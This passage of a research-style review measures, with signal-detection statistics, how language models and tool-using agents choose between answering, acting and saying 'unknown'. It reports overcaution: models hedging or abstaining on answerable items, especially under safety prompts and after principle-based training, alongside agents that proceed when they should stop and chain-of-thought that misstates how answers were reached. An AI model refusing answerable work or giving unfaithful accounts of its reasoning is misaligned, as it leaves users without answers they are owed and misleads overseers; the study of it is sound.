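In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) draws the same distinction for models' confidence in their factual answers. A model that can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones needs better training data or a better architecture, while one that separates them well but expresses its confidence poorly needs only recalibration.

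A low *d'* doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. The answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round, which no change of threshold could fix. After post-training, the sensitivity of the answers was 0.34 lower on average. On a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training instead repaired the answers of several base models. Post-training can therefore raise or lower sensitivity, so we can't safely assume that it affects only the criterion.

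### Testing the same item with and without the deciding fact

*H* and *F* are measured on different items, so any difference between the two sets can distort both numbers. If the undetermined items are shorter, for example, a model can get a high *d'* from length alone. If the determinate items need longer chains of reasoning, some false hedges result from that difficulty.

Paired items avoid most of this. Suppose the rule is that every cellist in the orchestra reads music, and the model must judge whether Ada reads music. One version of the item has the premise "Ada is a cellist in the orchestra" and the other has "Ada plays in the orchestra". The two versions share their subject, rule and wording, so a model that answers "true" to the first and "unknown" to the second must have responded to the deciding fact. Replacing that fact with an irrelevant one of similar form works better than deleting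 it, because deletion makes the undetermined version shorter.

#### AgentAbstain

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 263 pairs of tasks that they built in 42 simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task has a single change to the request, the tools or the data that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. In one of these changed tasks, the agent has to confirm that a slide deck is the approved 2024 version before summarising it, but a registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

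An agent that always acts or always abstains gets every pair wrong. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Liu and colleagues then computed *d'* and *c*, counting an abstention as a hit when the agent should have abstained and as a false alarm when it should have acted. A positive *c* therefore means a reluctance to abstain, as in a logic test.

| Model | *d'* | *c* |
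|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equally good at telling the cases apart, but GPT-5.5 needed much more evidence before it would stop. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, sensitivity barely changed, while the criterion (how much evidence the model needs before it stops) rose by 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.41. Converted to rates, V4 Pro abstained on about 46% of the tasks that called for it, down from 56%, and on 8% of the others, down from 13%. The change would look like an improvement if only the tasks that the agent should complete were measured. Liu and colleagues say that training which rewards action would produce this pattern, but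 they didn't test the training itself. GPT-5.5 had both better sensitivity and a higher criterion than GPT-5.4.

None of the 17 models had a negative criterion. The usual error in these tasks was to go ahead when something was wrong, which is the opposite of over-selecting "unknown". The 95% interval for each model's *d'* was about ±0.25, so a test of a few hundred pairs can separate the best models from the worst, but not models with similar scores.

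#### FlipAct

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes FlipAct, a set of 1,880 questions about whether to use a tool. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, and an industrial dehumidifier does the reverse. Pairing each tool with each room gives four questions that need the same knowledge, and for a given tool the answer depends only on the state of the room.

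A rule scores each question by how much closer to normal the tool would bring the room. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in the very dry room and −2 in the dangerously wet one. "Yes" is correct whenever the score is above zero. Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to how often each model answered "yes" at each score. The slope of the curve measures sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50% measures the criterion. Here the response is to act, so a *positive* criterion means the model holds back, which is the reverse of the sign convention for hedging.

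Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. In Qwen3, for instance, it rose from 0.34 in the 4-billion-parameter version to 0.58 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so size did not determine the criterion. Of the 21 models whose criterion could be measured well with reasoning switched off, 18 held back more than the rule warranted. Some of this was a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues tested 16 models with the question changed to "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant going ahead. For four of them, the results showed that their caution was mostly a preference for "no". The other twelve remained cautious.

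Two models with almost the same accuracy can need opposite corrections. On When2Call, another test of whether to use a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most items, including many where it shouldn't have. Dong and colleagues could shift a model's criterion without significantly changing its sensitivity, either by altering its internal activity or by training it to imitate a version altered this way. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy on held-out questions by 17 to 24 points and changed both criterion and sensitivity, but the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to other tests.

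"No" in FlipAct is a definite answer, so these results don't measure how readily the models would say "cannot be determined". A model's criterion may not even carry over from one test of when to act to another. Sensitivity on FlipAct predicted *d'* on three of four other tests, but the criterion on FlipAct had almost no correlation with *c* on three of the four. The criterion also depends on the prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found that all 13 of their models were more ready to refuse under system prompts that put refusing first than under ones that put answering first. Reports of *c* should therefore include the test and the wording that produced it.

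### What the right criterion is

A criterion of zero isn't automatically best. Suppose a right answer is worth *V*, a wrong answer costs *L* and an abstention costs *A*. If the model's definite answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and abstaining is worth −*A*. Answering is better when *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*A*, which rearranges to

> p > (L − A) / (V + L)

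The model should abstain when its confidence is below that level. For the dog owner who asks about prednisone without giving the dog's weight, if the right dose scores 1, a wrong dose −19 and a question about the weight −0.1, the threshold is 18.9/20, or 94.5%. For the team that wants to know whether Service F may go into production, a right answer still scores 1, but a wrong answer might score −1 and a needless request for information −0.5. The threshold is then 0.5/2, or 25%. If abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer.

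Several proposed scoring rules are special cases in which abstaining scores zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, awarding 1 point for a right answer and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. A deduction of 9 points gives a threshold of 90%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) starts from the penalty λ and derives the threshold λ/(1 + λ), which is the same rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − τ for a right answer and deducts τ for a wrong one, so the threshold is τ.

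A logic test differs from these settings because "unknown" can itself be the right answer. The choice then depends on how likely the item is to be undetermined and on the costs of a false hedge and a miss. At the threshold, the curve for undetermined items is exp(*d'c*) times as high as the curve for determinate ones. The threshold is in the best place when the expected costs of the two errors balance there, which gives

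> best c = (1/d') × ln[(share of determinate items × cost of a false hedge) / (share of undetermined items × cost of a miss)]

The best criterion is 0 when a test has equal numbers of determined and undetermined items and a miss is as bad as a false hedge. The pooled models' criterion of −0.32 would be ideal on such a test if a miss were about 1.6 times as bad as a false hedge. If only a third of the items were undetermined, a miss would have to be about 3.2 times as bad. Both ratios are plausible when an unsupported answer could hurt someone, so whether a negative criterion is a fault depends on how the model is used.

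When a model has poor sensitivity and can hardly tell the two kinds of item apart, it makes the fewest sorting errors by almost always choosing the more common kind, so the formula gives an extreme criterion. On FOLIO, Mistral's best criterion would be about 1.7, and it would choose "uncertain" on only about 4% of items.

Stating the penalties in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model adopts the matching threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. Limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. But with that limit in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 points.

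### Where the calculation can go wrong

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli tested a related assumption by comparing the probabilities that three small models gave to their right and wrong answers to trivia questions. The evidence for right answers was more spread out. The spread for wrong answers was an estimated 0.63 and 0.57 times as wide in two instruction-tuned models, and 0.78 times as wide in a base model. These ratios may not hold for the uncertainty option, but they make equal widths doubtful.

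If the curve for determinate items is *s* times as wide as the curve for undetermined ones, a suitable replacement for *d'* is

> dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

(Cacioli prints *s* in front of z(*H*), which would be correct if *s* were the inverse ratio.) With *s* at 0.6, the pooled models score 1.55 and GPT-4o scores 1.28, so their order reverses. Estimating *s* requires hit rates and false-hedge rates at several thresholds. One way to get them is to record the probability that the model gives to "unknown" and compute *H* and *F* at different cut-offs. The slope of z(*H*) against z(*F*) is then an estimate of *s*.

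On tests with three options, the calculation combines "true" and "false" into one category, so confusing those two answers has no effect on *d'*. The combined category can also hide a difference between true and false items. Mistral hedged on 21% of true items and 36% of false ones. Computed separately, its *d'* is 0.62 for telling undetermined items from true ones but only 0.19 for telling them from false ones. GPT-4o's two values are nearly equal, at 1.66 and 1.56. Reporting both values, along with the accuracy of the definite answers, solves both problems.

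Rates of 0% or 100% make z infinite. The usual remedy, the *log-linear correction*, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false hedges and 1 to the total number of items of each kind. The corrected *d'* then depends on the size of the test. A model that hedges on 27 of 30 undetermined items and none of 60 determinate ones gets a *d'* of 3.6. With ten times as many items and the same rates, it gets 4.4. Near the extremes, *d'* is better read as a lower bound, and a test with harder items would be more informative.

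Wrong gold labels limit *d'* too. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) corrected 8.4% of FOLIO's labels. If every error had confused determinate with undetermined items, and errors were equally common under both kinds of label, a model that answered every item correctly would score a hit rate of 91.6% and a false-hedge rate of 8.4%, giving a measured *d'* of about 2.8 and a criterion of zero.

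## What happens when an "unknown" option is added or removed

Hit rates and false-hedge rates measure how a model answers when "unknown" is an option, but not what it would answer without that option. To find out, Ling and colleagues gave three commercial models from 2026 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) the same items twice, once with only "true" and "false" as options and once with "Unknown" added.

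Each model judged 500 determinate items from FLD and 500 from FOLIO, and wrote out its reasoning before answering. It also answered 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets: ARC-Challenge (school science), MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (57 academic and other subjects) and LogiQA (reasoning questions from Chinese civil-service exams). These multiple-choice questions had "Unknown" added as a fifth option, which was never correct.

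On the true/false items, the extra option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, and no model chose "Unknown" for more than 7.4% of the questions in any set. Ling and colleagues conclude that the option leads models to select it even on questions they can answer. But accuracy would also fall if a model had been guessing and chose the new option instead.

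### Varying the option

Ling and colleagues repeated the true/false test with several changes to the prompt and the settings.

| Change | Effect on how often models chose the extra option |
|---|---|
| Options lettered A, B and C | 1.7 points on average, 6.3 at most |
| "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" instead of "Unknown" | no significant change |
| "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" | 2.5 points on average, 6.2 at most |
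| Extra option listed first, second or third | 4.1 points at most |
| Temperature raised from 0 to 2 | up by 7.4 points at most |

The results for order and lettering show that these models weren't simply picking the last option or the letter C. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples its words, also made little difference, although only Gemini and a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, were tested for this.

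Models chose the random word "Triangular" almost as often as "Unknown", and chose "Cerulean" significantly less often than "Unknown" in only two of the six combinations of model and dataset. Ling and colleagues infer that an extra option triggers abstention whatever the option means. A simpler explanation is possible, because the instruction above the options still asked whether the statement was true, false or "undetermined" ("uncertain" on FOLIO). A person who decided that the statement was undetermined, and could choose only True, False or Triangular, would pick Triangular too. A test of whether an extra option attracts answers by itself would also have to remove the third category from the instruction.

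Abstention was also stable. Ling and colleagues gave each abstained item to the same model three more times, and it chose "Unknown" all three times for 66.1% of them. If every item had the same chance of drawing an "Unknown" on every attempt, 8.2% would be expected. The gap rules out random noise but doesn't show a bias, because a model that can't solve certain items would also abstain on them each time.

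All three models abstained more often on items with longer proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.32 between the number of steps and abstention. This is also consistent with a model failing to follow long proofs. But the abstention rate could exceed 20% even on items that needed only one to three steps, where that explanation is less convincing.

### What a model that only guesses less would do

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and has no idea about the rest. With only "true" and "false" on offer, it guesses the rest and gets half of them right:

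> accuracy without the option = k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2

Once "Unknown" is available, a model with no bias towards it answers the items it can solve and abstains on the others, so its accuracy falls to *k*. We can predict this from its accuracy without the option, because *k* is twice that accuracy minus 1. The predictions in this table are calculated from the published accuracies on FLD, and Ling and colleagues do not report them.

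| Model on FLD | Accuracy without the option | Predicted accuracy with it | Observed accuracy with it | Predicted "Unknown" | Observed "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 43.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.8% | 23.2% | 76.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 47.0% | 38.6% |

All three predicted accuracies are within four points of the observed ones. GPT-5.4-nano's abstentions on FLD could reflect genuine uncertainty, although Ling and colleagues call them the clearest case against it because the model abstained on more items (69.4%) than it had answered correctly without the option (61.9%). Guessing on every item would score about 50%, so a model that scored 61.9% by knowing some answers and guessing the others would be guessing on 76.2% of the items. It would have good reason to abstain on all of those, which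 is more than GPT-5.4-nano did.

The size of the accuracy loss tests the same idea on FOLIO. A coin-toss guess is right half the time, so honest abstention, which replaces such guesses with "Unknown", should lower accuracy by half the abstention rate. Subtracting the FLD results from the pooled ones gives an average abstention rate of about 18.9% on FOLIO, which predicts a loss of 9.4 points. The actual average loss is about 10.8 points. On FLD, the predicted loss is 25.1 points and the actual loss is 28.8. Honest abstention would account for roughly seven eighths of the loss on both datasets.

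A large fall in accuracy is therefore no proof of a bias. It is mostly what would happen if the models stopped guessing.

The know-or-guess model can be checked against people's exam results. In *The don't know option in progress testing*, Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015) split a true/false test for 337 Dutch radiology residents into two halves. Each resident took one half with a "don't know" option and a penalty for wrong answers, and the other half with neither. Wrong guesses cancel out right ones on average, so the number right minus the number wrong should equal *k* whether a resident guesses or abstains. Residents without the option got 65.4% and 67.5% right on the two halves, which implies scores of 30.8% and 35.0%. Residents with the option scored nearly the same on those halves, 31.5% and 34.3%.

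The language models don't fit quite as well. On FLD with the option, their right-minus-wrong scores were 48.4%, 15.8% and 46.8%, between 6 and 8 points below what their known shares predict. Sampling error on 500 items is at least about 3 points, so the shortfall is only suggestive for any one model, but all three fell short. Some abstentions seem to have replaced answers that were better than guesses.

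### Making the models answer

If a model abstains only when it has no idea, it should get half of the abstained items right when it has to choose "true" or "false". Ling and colleagues made models choose on the items where they had abstained, and the models got 66.1% right. (The share of items on which they abstained three times running is also 66.1%, by coincidence.) Accuracy ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD to 83.4% for the best combination of model and dataset.

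Putting 66.1% into the know-or-guess formula gives a known share of about 32%, which Ling and colleagues call a strict lower bound on the share of abstentions that don't reflect genuine uncertainty. That claim is too strong because the formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that was 66% sure of every item would get the same result without knowing any answer for certain, and whether it should abstain would depend on how bad a mistake would be.

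This kind of partial knowledge also appears in exams. According to *The progress test of medicine*, an account of Dutch testing, students who would have chosen the question mark, meaning "don't know", also had to indicate the answer they thought most likely. The percentage correct was higher when those answers were counted, which the account treats as evidence of partial knowledge. Some students also abstain more than others who know as much. In *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025) followed 5,914 students whose test changed to one without the question mark. Among students with similar scores on the old test, those who had left more questions unanswered generally did better on the new one, and this effect was strongest in the first year of study.

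The models' 66.1% is also hard to interpret because the rerun did more than remove an option. It continued the earlier conversation and included an instruction to pay more attention and a statement that the item could be reasoned out. This gave the model a second attempt and indicated that "Unknown" had been wrong.

The original run without the option is a cleaner test, and its accuracy on the abstained items can be estimated. When the option was added, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and abstention rose by 34.5 points. If the models' other answers stayed the same, they had originally answered about 57% of the abstained items correctly (19.8/34.5). The known share is then about 15%, less than half of the estimate from the rerun.

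Both estimates are above chance, so ignorance alone doesn't explain all the abstentions. It may explain most of GPT-5.4-nano's abstentions on FLD, where its forced accuracy of 52.5% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. That combination also had the highest abstention rate of the six. Moon had the same difficulty with small open models on factual questions. The fully trained versions were right on only 35% to 61% of the items when forced to answer, so their poor scores under a penalty could have come from not knowing the answers or from deciding badly whether to answer.

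### What the models wrote about their abstentions

Whenever a model answered "Unknown", Ling and colleagues asked it to choose between two reasons: it had found the question too difficult and given up, or the information was insufficient to determine any answer. Every model chose insufficient information in at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset, although every item had a definite answer.

This counts against the idea that a model abstains to report its own limits. A model that had detected a failure in its reasoning could have chosen that as the reason. But a model that looked for a proof, missed it and concluded that none existed would be reporting its conclusion accurately by choosing "insufficient information".

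One published example looks like that. In this FLD item, the model has to judge the statement "Kendra is presidential", which follows from the facts in four steps. When the only options were "true" and "false", GPT-5.4-nano found the whole chain. When "Unknown" was also an option, it found the last rule in the chain, under which Kendra is presidential if a certain greenbottle "is a thirstiness". It wrote that no fact states this about the greenbottle and stopped without looking for another rule that would imply it. Ling and colleagues comment that the model gave up the derivation once "Unknown" was available.

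So the "Unknown" option may work by ending the search early. It lets the model answer when its search fails, whereas with only two options the model has a reason to keep looking. This would also explain why models abstain more often when proofs are longer. A single example can't show how common this is, but researchers can test the idea by checking whether the reasoning is shorter or covers fewer of the needed facts when "Unknown" is available.

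#### Reading the reasoning automatically

Ling and colleagues suspected instead that the reasoning often reaches the correct answer and the model then replaces it with "Unknown". They used a separate language-inference model to classify whether each piece of reasoning supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. The inference model failed to find the correct answer in 34.4% of the reasoning written without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% of the reasoning written with it. That 2.6-point rise is much smaller than the 19.8-point fall in accuracy.

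For the abstained items, however, the reader found the correct answer in 40.6% of cases and the opposite answer in 37.4%. When the reasoning appeared to take a side, it took the right one 52.0% of the time, which is no better than chance. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that an answer can be recovered from every abstention. Without the "unknown" option, the reasoning on these same items was right in 58.2% of the cases where it took a side, close to the 57% estimated above from the accuracies.

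The method may also classify noncommittal reasoning as committed. Because the reader could process only a short passage at a time, Ling and colleagues split long reasoning into overlapping passages and used the one with the strongest evidence either way. One bold sentence could therefore outweigh a cautious conclusion. They point out that this inflates right and wrong verdicts equally, which protects the comparison between the two, but the true share of noncommittal reasoning could be higher than the reported 22.1%.

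In another published example, a FOLIO item states that all employees are wage earners, that all wage earners are human, that Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, and that he is either a human or a phone. The statement "Jack is a thing and an iPhone" is false, because Jack must be human and so can't be a phone, provided that "either ... or" rules out his being both. GPT-5.4-nano wrote that Jack *could* be a human who isn't a phone, so the statement didn't follow, and answered "Uncertain". The automatic reader classified this reasoning as matching "false", and Ling and colleagues agreed with that classification. But a possible case in which a statement is false shows only that the statement doesn't follow, so on the open-world reading that FOLIO uses, the model's reasoning supports "uncertain". The model didn't work out that Jack can't be a phone, so its answer didn't override a correct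 conclusion.

A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how it reached its answer, even when a reader understands the reasoning correctly. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models tended to answer "no" to both, or "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did so systematically on 13.5% of pairs. Allowing "N/A" as an answer lowered its rate only to 12.8%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 7.4% to 4.8%.

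### Why multiple-choice questions gave a different result

Easy questions alone don't explain why the models rarely chose "Unknown" on the multiple-choice questions. On LogiQA, the three models' accuracy without the option ranged from 50.6% to 73.4%. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the share of questions they knew is (4 × accuracy − 1)/3, or 34% to 65%. If they had abstained whenever they didn't know, they would have chosen "Unknown" on 35% to 66% of the questions, but they chose it on at most 7.4%.

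Some of the wrong answers on LogiQA were probably confident mistakes, which the know-or-guess model doesn't account for. But if models abstain on FLD because they don't know the answer, it's hard to see why they would almost never do so on LogiQA. More likely, "Unknown" meant something different in the two tests. The FLD prompt presented "undetermined" as one of three verdicts on the statement. The LogiQA prompt listed "Unknown" after four substantive answers, with an instruction to select one of the options and nothing to suggest that a question might have no answer.

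Ling and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of question. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Princeton, shows that GPT-4o over-abstains even on multiple-choice questions when the prompt encourages abstention. The model was given 1,000 factual questions with four options, and then the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The second prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and advised that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 30.0%, and it abstained on 56.6% of the questions.

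The know-or-guess formula predicts an accuracy of 51.6%, so honest abstention accounts for far less than the full loss here. If GPT-4o's other answers stayed the same, it had previously been right on about 60% of the questions it now abstained on, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

GPT-4o's abstentions depended on its confidence, though, which Kumaran and colleagues had measured for each answer before they introduced the option. A confidence 10 points higher made abstention about 12 points less likely, and the model was as likely to answer as to abstain at about 77% confidence. It appears to have used real information about its own uncertainty but required high confidence to answer, as the prompt encouraged. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions in the same phase, so the effect of such a prompt depends heavily on the model. In medicine, too, *Knowing When to Abstain*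 (2026) found that offering an explicit option to abstain increased abstention far more than altering the questions did.

Adding an "unknown" option can also change which of the other answers a model chooses, even if it rarely chooses the new option. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) added "I don't know" at a random position to four-option questions for four small models. The models rarely chose it, and their average error rate fell by only 2.25 points. But on 100 questions from one difficult set, a Qwen model changed 21 of its wrong answers to a different substantive option and only 2 to "I don't know". Treating every changed answer as an abstention cut the average error rate from 40% to 20%, but also discarded some correct answers.

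Removing the option can have a similar side effect. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) reports that, on farming images, MiniCPM lost up to 2.7 points of accuracy without the "I don't know" option, even though it had almost never chosen it. Three models that had chosen it more often gained 1.5 to 2.4 points. Comparing total accuracies would miss most of these changes.

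### How to run the test

The following version of the experiment avoids the main ambiguities. It needs only a set of logic items and access to the model's answers.

1. Collect about 500 determinate items with checked labels, half true and half false. Make an undetermined version of each by replacing a deciding fact with an irrelevant one.
2. Write one neutral instruction for every run, such as "Choose the option that best describes the statement, given the premises." Don't mention a third category outside the list of options.
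3. Put each determinate item to the model in a new conversation, with only "true" and "false" as options. Do this twice. The proportion of answers that change between the two runs shows how much movement to expect by chance.
4. Repeat with "unknown" added to the list, rotating the order of the options. Add the option and keep the others.
5. For each item, record the answer without the option next to the answer with it. Count separately the right answers that became "unknown", the wrong answers that became "unknown", and the switches between "true" and "false".
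6. Repeat step 4 with a random word in place of "unknown". Since the instruction no longer mentions a third category, a model that still chooses the word often is responding to the extra option itself.
7. Run the undetermined versions with "unknown" available, to check that the model still recognises them.

Step 4 adds an option instead of replacing one because a replacement can change the correct answer. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) replaced one randomly chosen option with "None of the above", which became the correct answer whenever it replaced the original correct answer. Accuracy fell by 12.1 points on average across 18 models. That drop measures how well models detect that the right answer is missing, so it can't be compared with the drop from adding an option that is always wrong.

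The most informative number, from step 5, is the model's accuracy without the "unknown" option on the items where it chose "unknown" when it could. Suppose there are 150 such items. If the model was right on about 75 without the option, it was guessing, so choosing "unknown" didn't replace answers it knew. If it was right on 135, the option replaced answers it could reliably give. With 150 items, the margin of error near 50% is about 8 percentage points either way.

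A result in between, such as 100 out of 150, could mean that the model knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest, or that it was about two-thirds sure of each. Asking each item ten times without the "unknown" option, with some randomness in the sampling, helps distinguish these two cases. If the model knew a third of the answers, it should get about 50 items right every time and the others right about half the time. If it was about two-thirds sure of each, it should get most items right six or seven times in ten.

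## Tasks on which models choose the uncertain answer too often or too rarely

Three 2026 models chose "Unknown" on about a third of the logic items from FLD and FOLIO that had a definite answer, but rarely did so on multiple-choice questions, so a result from one kind of test may not hold for another. On questions about stereotypes, sentence pairs, fact-checking and missing information, some models choose the uncertainty option too often and others too rarely. Some of these tests can reveal only one of the two errors, so not all of the results conflict.

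### Questions about stereotypes

Half of the questions in BBQ are ambiguous, meaning the scene omits the fact needed to decide the answer, and the other half are disambiguated, meaning the scene includes it. A model that always answered "unknown" would get every ambiguous question right and every disambiguated question wrong.

Parrish and colleagues also measure how far a model's answers lean towards stereotypes. For the ambiguous half, their formula is

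> bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of named answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

A model that never names anyone has an accuracy of 100% on the ambiguous half and therefore a bias score of zero, however strongly it would stereotype if it did answer. A developer who looked only at this half would count any increase in hedging as an improvement. But hedging is an error in the disambiguated half, where the scene gives the answer.

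When BBQ came out, models usually erred by choosing "unknown" too rarely. None of the models Parrish and colleagues tested answered more than 67.5% of the ambiguous half correctly. In one scene, a college tour visits the rooms of an obese student and a student who isn't obese. Asked whose room was sloppy, a question-answering model called UnifiedQA named the obese student 80% of the time and chose "unknown" the other 20%.

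#### Adding principles to the prompt

In a recent experiment, changing only the prompt moved one model from hedging too little to hedging too much. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a training method in which a model drafts a response, criticises the draft against a list of principles in the prompt, and then revises it. To check for side effects, they gave a model 2,052 questions from each half of BBQ, before and after this training. The model was already instruction-tuned at the start, so the comparison provides no evidence about base models.

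The experiment used three prompts. One had no principles. A "safety" prompt had four: don't choose a person because of a stereotype, rely on the context instead of the person's group, don't infer anything from a person's group, and choose "unknown" when the context doesn't determine the answer. A "harmful" prompt had four principles with the opposite instructions.

| Model and prompt | Ambiguous half correct | Disambiguated half correct | Estimated "unknown" answers in the disambiguated half |
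|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no principles | 25.7% | 86.9% | about 0% |
| Before training, safety | 92.4% | 48.8% | about 50% |
| Before training, harmful | 4.5% | 89.4% | about 0% |
| After training, no principles | 45.1% | 80.0% | about 8% |
| After training, safety | 97.0% | 5.4% | about 93% |
| After training, harmful | 98.2% | 10.8% | about 86% |

Bell and colleagues don't report the last column, and accuracy gives only an upper limit on it, because some errors may be wrong names. The bias score for this half counts only answers that name someone, so its margin of error can be used to estimate how many there were. If *s* is the bias score and *m* its 95% margin, the number of named answers is about 3.84 × (1 − *s*²)/*m*². For the untrained model with the safety principles, *s* is 0.118 and *m* is 0.061, so it named someone about 1,020 times. It got 1,001 questions right, so almost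 all of its errors must have been "unknown" or unreadable replies. Without the principles, almost all of its errors were wrong names. The estimate is approximate because it treats the questions as independent.

Before training, the safety principles raised the predicted share of "unknown" across both halves from about 13% to about 71%, while the gold share was 50%. The principle about "unknown" asked for exactly the answers that BBQ counts as correct, so a model that followed it would have lost no accuracy in the disambiguated half. But the model also applied it to about half of the scenes that did determine the answer. The other principles may have contributed, since naming any person in a scene about stereotypes can look like stereotyping, but Bell and colleagues didn't test the four separately.

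After training, the model with the safety principles answered "unknown" almost regardless of the scene. It became much worse at telling the two halves apart, with sensitivity (d') falling from about 1.4 to 0.4. It also became much more inclined to give that answer, as its criterion (c) fell from about −0.7 to −1.7.

The harmful prompt had a similar effect on the trained model, although it told the model to name a person when the context was unclear. Refusing to follow harmful principles would explain the "unknown" answers in the ambiguous half, where they were correct, but not those in the other half, where the scene supplied an answer that required no stereotype. Without any principles in the prompt, the trained model still chose "unknown" on only about 27% of questions, although it was correct on half. Its heavy over-selection therefore required both the training and a list of principles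 to reflect on.

#### Smaller models without added principles

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) tested instruction-tuned versions of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Even without such a prompt, the models were usually less accurate on the disambiguated half than on the ambiguous half, which the researchers interpret as excessive caution about sensitive groups.

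They then trained the models to prefer the correct answers to gender questions from both halves of BBQ, and tested them on every category. Average accuracy in the disambiguated half rose by 26.4 points for Mistral, 11.4 for Llama and 5.5 for Qwen. Part of Mistral's improvement came from following the reply format rather than from being less cautious. Before the training, it often ignored the instruction to reply with a single letter, and its share of valid replies in this half later rose by roughly 4 to 11 points, depending on the category. Llama and Qwen already followed the format, so they must have chosen the correct answer more often, but the accuracy figures don't show whether it replaced "unknown" or a wrong name.

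Training reduced overuse of the uncertain answer overall, but in the ambiguous half, accuracy on questions about physical appearance fell significantly for all three models. Llama and Qwen gave valid replies as often as before, so they must have named people more often when the scene didn't justify it.

### Sentence pairs

Llama 2 chose "neutral" far too often on ANLI, a set of natural language inference pairs that people wrote to trip up language models. In *More Samples or More Prompts?*, Yao, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested it on 1,000 pairs, 333 of them neutral, using three differently worded instructions. It answered "neutral" 808, 668 and 785 times. With the first instruction, it therefore wrongly answered "neutral" on at least 475 of the 667 other pairs, or 71%.

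Yao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 may have overfitted to inference tasks with the same three labels, but they didn't test that explanation. They dropped the model from their main experiments. The excess varied by 14 points across the three instruction wordings, but none of them removed it.

Later models mostly choose the uncertain answer too rarely on another balanced test. For *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), de Paiva, Gao and colleagues took about 30 sentences from abstracts in category theory, a branch of mathematics, and wrote sentences that followed from each one, contradicted it or did neither ("neutral"). Each label was correct for a third of the 279 resulting pairs. Eight of the ten models tested chose "neutral" less often than it was correct. The exceptions were Llama 2 and a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

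Llama 3.1 70B similarly chose "neutral" too rarely on financial text. In one set of 2,057 pairs based on company filings, annual reports and earnings calls, "neutral" was correct for 490 pairs, but the model chose it 351 times. In a second set of 1,247 pairs, it was correct for 505, and the model chose it 336 times. Both error rates can be calculated from the published counts for all of these results except Llama 2's on ANLI, for which only a minimum can be calculated.

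| Test and model | "Neutral" correct | "Neutral" chosen | Hit rate | False-hedge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
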